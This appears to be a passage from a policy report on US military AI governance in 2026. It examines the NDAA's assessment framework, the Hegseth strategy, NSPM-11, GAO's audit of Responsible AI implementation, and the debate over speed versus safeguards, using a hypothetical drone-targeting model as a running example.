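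| AI strategy (January 2026) | Secretary of Defense | Documents that let other companies connect their components |
| NSPM-11 (June 2026) | The President | Testing, monitoring and general AI training |

### What Congress requires

*FY2026 NDAA, Section 1533* (2025) requires the department to form a team led by CDAO and write a standard framework for assessing its AI models. The framework must include requirements for documenting a model's development, procedures for testing it, and "compliance with ethical principles". The documentation requirements would partly overlap with the "traceable" principle. But the section doesn't name the five principles of 2020, so the team could presumably choose others. It also doesn't require any operator or commander to understand a model.

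The deadlines are long. The team has until 1 June 2027 to finish the framework, and the department has until 1 January 2028 to assess its major AI systems. Basumallik, Jumper and Arnold (2026), in *The NDAA*, point out that Congress set no performance thresholds and left terms such as "governance structures" undefined. They also question the definition of a major system, which covers only systems with at least 500 users a year, though the most powerful systems may have far fewer.

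A brigade with 40 drone operators falls well below that number. If the army gave the drone to 15 such brigades, the 600 operators would be enough, and the department would have to assess the system if it also met the other conditions, such as a link to an information system whose compromise would do serious harm. The number of users is a poor guide to danger, because a targeting tool with 200 users could not qualify even though a payroll tool with 10,000 could.

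Congress watches the weapons directive more closely. According to Basumallik and colleagues, the department must notify the defence committees within 30 days of waiving Directive 3000.09 and give its reasons in unclassified form. An earlier law requires the department to brief them within 30 days of any change to the directive. So if the department has already issued the update due in September 2026, the committees should know, even though the public doesn't. None of these laws requires notice when the department sets aside the "traceable" principle for an unarmed drone.

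### The January 2026 strategy

The strategy of 9 January 2026 is a six-page memorandum from Pete Hegseth, the defence secretary, issued under his department's secondary name (Department of War, 2026). It changes the meaning of "Responsible AI", which in the 2022 Pathway meant putting the ethical principles into practice. Under a heading that replaces "Utopian Idealism" with "Hard-Nosed Realism", Hegseth applies the phrase to two rules for choosing models. The department must avoid models with ideological "tuning" that interferes with truthful answers, and it must use models whose makers don't restrict lawful military applications. Contracts for AI services had to include "any lawful use" wording within 180 days, by 8 July.

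A model can meet both rules and still be poorly documented and untested in snow. The rule against ideological tuning might give officials a reason to ask for training records, which could show how a developer had trained a model. But Hegseth told CDAO to set benchmarks for objectivity instead, and benchmarks test only a model's outputs.

Hegseth also ordered CDAO to make all existing AI policy guidance consistent with the strategy. The "traceable" principle doesn't contradict the strategy, so CDAO could leave it unchanged. The strategy's tone may matter more than its orders, because an official who has read that "speed wins" could easily decide that a full data card takes too long.

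The order to deploy the latest models within 30 days of public release makes speed a main criterion for buying them. It concerns general-purpose models from commercial vendors, so it would apply to a language model that summarises patrol reports but not to a contractor's vehicle-recognition model. If testers needed two weeks to measure how often a new version of the language model left a vehicle out of its summaries, and the unit needed another ten days to brief its officers, they could finish in 24 days. If the same testers also had to check translation and target selection, one after the other at two weeks each, testing alone would take 42 days. The department would then have to hire more testers, miss the deadline, or let officers use the new version for untested tasks.

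Hegseth created a monthly "Barrier Removal Board" that can waive any requirement not set by statute. His list of "blockers" includes testing, evaluation and certification. On its face, the Board could excuse a project from the "traceable" principle or from a winter test, and the strategy doesn't require it to publish its waivers. It could not waive section 1533, but the framework that section requires isn't due until mid-2027.

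The under secretary for research and engineering is responsible for setting up the Board. According to GAO, the same under secretary has overseen CDAO since August 2025; before that, CDAO reported directly to the Deputy Secretary. One official therefore supervises both the office in charge of the AI principles and the board that can waive them. This could help CDAO raise problems early, but its objections would go to someone whose job is to remove barriers.

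Parts of the strategy could improve understanding. Programme managers must obtain enough documentation for other companies to connect their own components to a system. For a drone, that documentation would describe the interfaces but probably not the images used to train its model. Developers should also gather operators' feedback "within days not years", so an operator who reports that a drone marks haystacks as tanks might see a corrected model within the month.

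### What NSPM-11 adds

In June, President Trump gave many of the same priorities the force of a presidential order. NSPM-11 replaced a Biden-era memorandum, and Small Wars Journal's *Speed Over Caution* (2026) describes the change as a shift from putting cautious governance first to putting adoption first. The White House organises the policy under four pillars:

- Adoption: agencies should make the most advanced models widely available "without delay".
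- Adaptation: they should draw on commercial and open-source AI from many suppliers, and choose technology suited to its intended use.
- Assurance: they should make sure that AI is reliable, robust, steerable and controllable, and test it rigorously.
- Accountability: commanders and agency heads remain answerable for protecting free speech, privacy and other civil liberties.

"Steerability" means the ability to shape a system's internal behaviour so that it pursues given objectives. The contractor could steer the drone's model by retraining it to stop marking tractors, without finding out why it had marked them. Controllability, which requires people to monitor a system and correct it, comes closer to requiring functional understanding. But the public text doesn't mention traceability or explainability. It defines "AI incident response" to include analysing malfunctions, which would be hard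 to do without records, but doesn't use the term elsewhere. The memorandum orders a classified annex, which may contain more.

Under the assurance pillar, agencies must ensure, through contracts or other means, that no company can materially modify an AI system that personnel depend on without the government's knowledge and approval. This rule could help with a problem that the DoD principle leaves open. If the contractor retrains the drone's model, somebody in government should find out and could tell the commander who learned the old error rates, though the rule doesn't require them to.

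The definition of robustness is also demanding. A robust system maintains a level of performance in varied circumstances, "including outside intended operating conditions". The model trained on summer images wouldn't meet this standard, and a drone that did would need fewer warnings about snow.

The law firm Crowell & Moring expects the pillars to become contract requirements (*National Security Memorandum Aims to Accelerate Deployment of AI and Streamline Procurement*, 2026). If they do, a contracting officer who works from them will ask for tests and for protection against unapproved changes, but may not think to ask for access to the training images, because the pillars don't mention it.

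### Whether the 2020 principles still stand

As of early December 2026, the department has not publicly withdrawn its five principles. Neither the January strategy nor NSPM-11 mentions them, and Defense One's *Grok is in, ethics are out in Pentagon's new AI-acceleration strategy* (2026) called them "conspicuously absent" from the strategy. But the latest public version of Directive 3000.09 still contains them, and American diplomats cited them at the United Nations in 2025 as proof of high standards. In October 2026, GAO described Responsible AI as the approach that puts the principles into practice.

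The principles therefore remain policy, although Hegseth and Trump have each ordered officials to bring older policy into line, which could change them. The drone's programme manager has good grounds for treating the "traceable" principle as in force, but little reason to expect a senior official to ask about it.

### What GAO found

GAO's report of 14 October 2026 is the best public evidence on whether the department follows its own approach. GAO surveyed ten components: the Army, Navy, Air Force, Space Force, Marine Corps, Special Operations Command, Cyber Command and three defence agencies. Between 12 June and 14 August 2025, each answered questions about one use of AI. The table gives the main results as EconoTimes reports them. The "tenets" are the six priorities in the Deputy Secretary's 2021 memorandum.

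| Subject | Answers |
|---|---|
| Requirements that match the Responsible AI tenets | 4 of 10 said there were none |
| Continuous monitoring of outputs after deployment | 7 expected it, 3 didn't know |
| Operational risks | 6 had identified some, 4 had not |
| Oversight bodies set up or begun in guidance | 9 of 10 |
| Oversight activities set up or begun in guidance | 7 of 10 |

The components had made more progress creating committees than setting requirements for particular systems. A project with no requirement based on a tenet may still have good records, because a contract can call for a model card without linking it to the tenet. But testers can't fail a system for not meeting a tenet unless there is a written requirement to test against.

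The Air Force's response bears most directly on traceability. Bot Mutiny's *Pentagon Responsible AI* (2026) reports that the Air Force described industry partners' proprietary models as lacking transparency in data, algorithms or model characteristics. The Air Force was therefore reporting a shortfall in what the "traceable" principle requires for these models. A Marine Corps response said that Responsible AI tools weren't available on classified systems, where teams presumably do much of their targeting work.

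The survey can't show how well users understand their systems, because GAO questioned components and did not test operators. A component could truthfully report that it monitors its drone's outputs even if its operators do not know that the boxes fail in snow.

GAO cautions that its sample of ten cases can't represent the whole department, which has 378 reported uses of AI. Even if GAO had picked the ten at random, four out of ten would be consistent with a true share anywhere from about 12 to 74 per cent. The respondents were also describing their own projects, so their admissions are more credible than their claims of progress.

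GAO's findings about the central programme don't depend on the sample. By April 2026, the department had finished 35 of the Pathway's 64 lines of effort (55 per cent), one fewer than its own target for September 2024. That target was 56 per cent, rising to 76 per cent by September 2025 and 84 per cent by September 2026, according to Bureaucracy Times' *Pentagon Pushes Battlefield AI While Oversight Plan Falls Behind Its Own Targets* (2026).

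CDAO counted finished efforts but had no measure of whether Responsible AI was working. Appointing an official could count the same as discovering that a drone fails in winter, although only the discovery would change what an operator does.

The office behind the programme was also understaffed, with three of its ten authorised posts filled by February 2026, according to *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department's ambitions* (Oliverio, 2026). CDAO officials told GAO that they were unlikely to fill the others during a reorganisation. The services do most of the work of reviewing the 378 reported uses, which would otherwise come to 126 for each of the three staff.

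The Responsible AI Working Council, where the services and agencies coordinate, did not meet from late 2024 until August 2025. Officials blamed competing work, including a toolkit for generative AI. During that time, according to Bot Mutiny, the Air Force struggled to get examples of good practice from other components while it built its own oversight system, and Joint Staff officials struggled to coordinate their share of the Pathway. The council still has no charter setting out its duties or how often it meets, and GAO warned that it could stop meeting again.

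The department had applied the principles weakly for years before its leaders stopped mentioning them, so Hegseth's strategy is not to blame for all this. The survey ended almost five months before the strategy appeared, and the council's long gap began before Trump returned to office. An earlier evaluation by the department's inspector general, DoD OIG, found that CDAO was overdue with its AI policy and that other offices were unsure what CDAO was responsible for.

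GAO recommended that CDAO give the council a charter and address the staff shortage. The department agreed to both recommendations by email. GAO set no completion date, according to EconoTimes. GAO also suggested that Congress consider ordering the department to carry out older recommendations on AI, including those on its workforce.

### The argument over speed

Hegseth argues for speed on the assumption that military AI is a race, writing that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". *Artificial Intelligence and a Reconfiguration of Military Power* (Annett and Giordano, 2026) reports that Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering, has stressed that the department historically used too little AI. On this view, every month of review leaves soldiers with worse tools than they could have had.

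The drone example shows how strong this argument can be. Suppose the old model marks 95 per cent of military vehicles and wrongly marks 4 per cent of civilian ones, and a new version cuts that error rate to 1 per cent. Out of 10,000 vehicles on a road where 1 per cent are military, the old model produces 95 right boxes and 396 wrong ones, while the new version produces 95 right and 99 wrong. Even an operator who has studied the old model closely must sort through 491 boxes, compared with 194 for an operator who knows nothing about the new version. Holding the new version back for months until everyone has finished a course could lead to deaths.

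Supporters of speed can also cite GAO's findings. The older approach produced 64 lines of effort, a council that stopped meeting and an office with seven empty posts. It isn't obvious that any of this helped operators understand their systems, and field experiments with quick feedback might teach operators more.

Critics reply that the new approach removes safeguards just as more people begin to rely on AI. EPIC's *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026) accuses the administration of paying "lip service" to constitutional rights and privacy. Defense One argues that the strategy neither repeats nor cancels the department's preference for human control, so commanders may each interpret it differently or ignore it, which the missing ethical principles are supposed to prevent.

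The critics' case is stronger under an "any lawful use" standard. If the law is the main limit on how a unit uses a model, more depends on the commander's judgement of whether a strike is lawful. Trump told *Time* in April that a human would always make lethal decisions, Good Morning America reported, but that human would still have to recognise a wrong box.

The argument for speed also depends on the new version being better where the unit will use it. Nobody can know this without tests, which Hegseth lists among the possible blockers. If a company releases a model in July and the department tests it only on fresh images, the new version could look four times better and still perform worse in January than the old one.

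Safeguards also do not always slow adoption. According to GAO, the Pathway's rationale was that Responsible AI would speed up adoption by giving people grounds for trust. Filling seven posts would hardly delay a department of three million people. Even a team with a 30-day deadline has time to write "nobody has tested this version in snow" in the operator's briefing, if someone has kept a list of what the testers tried.
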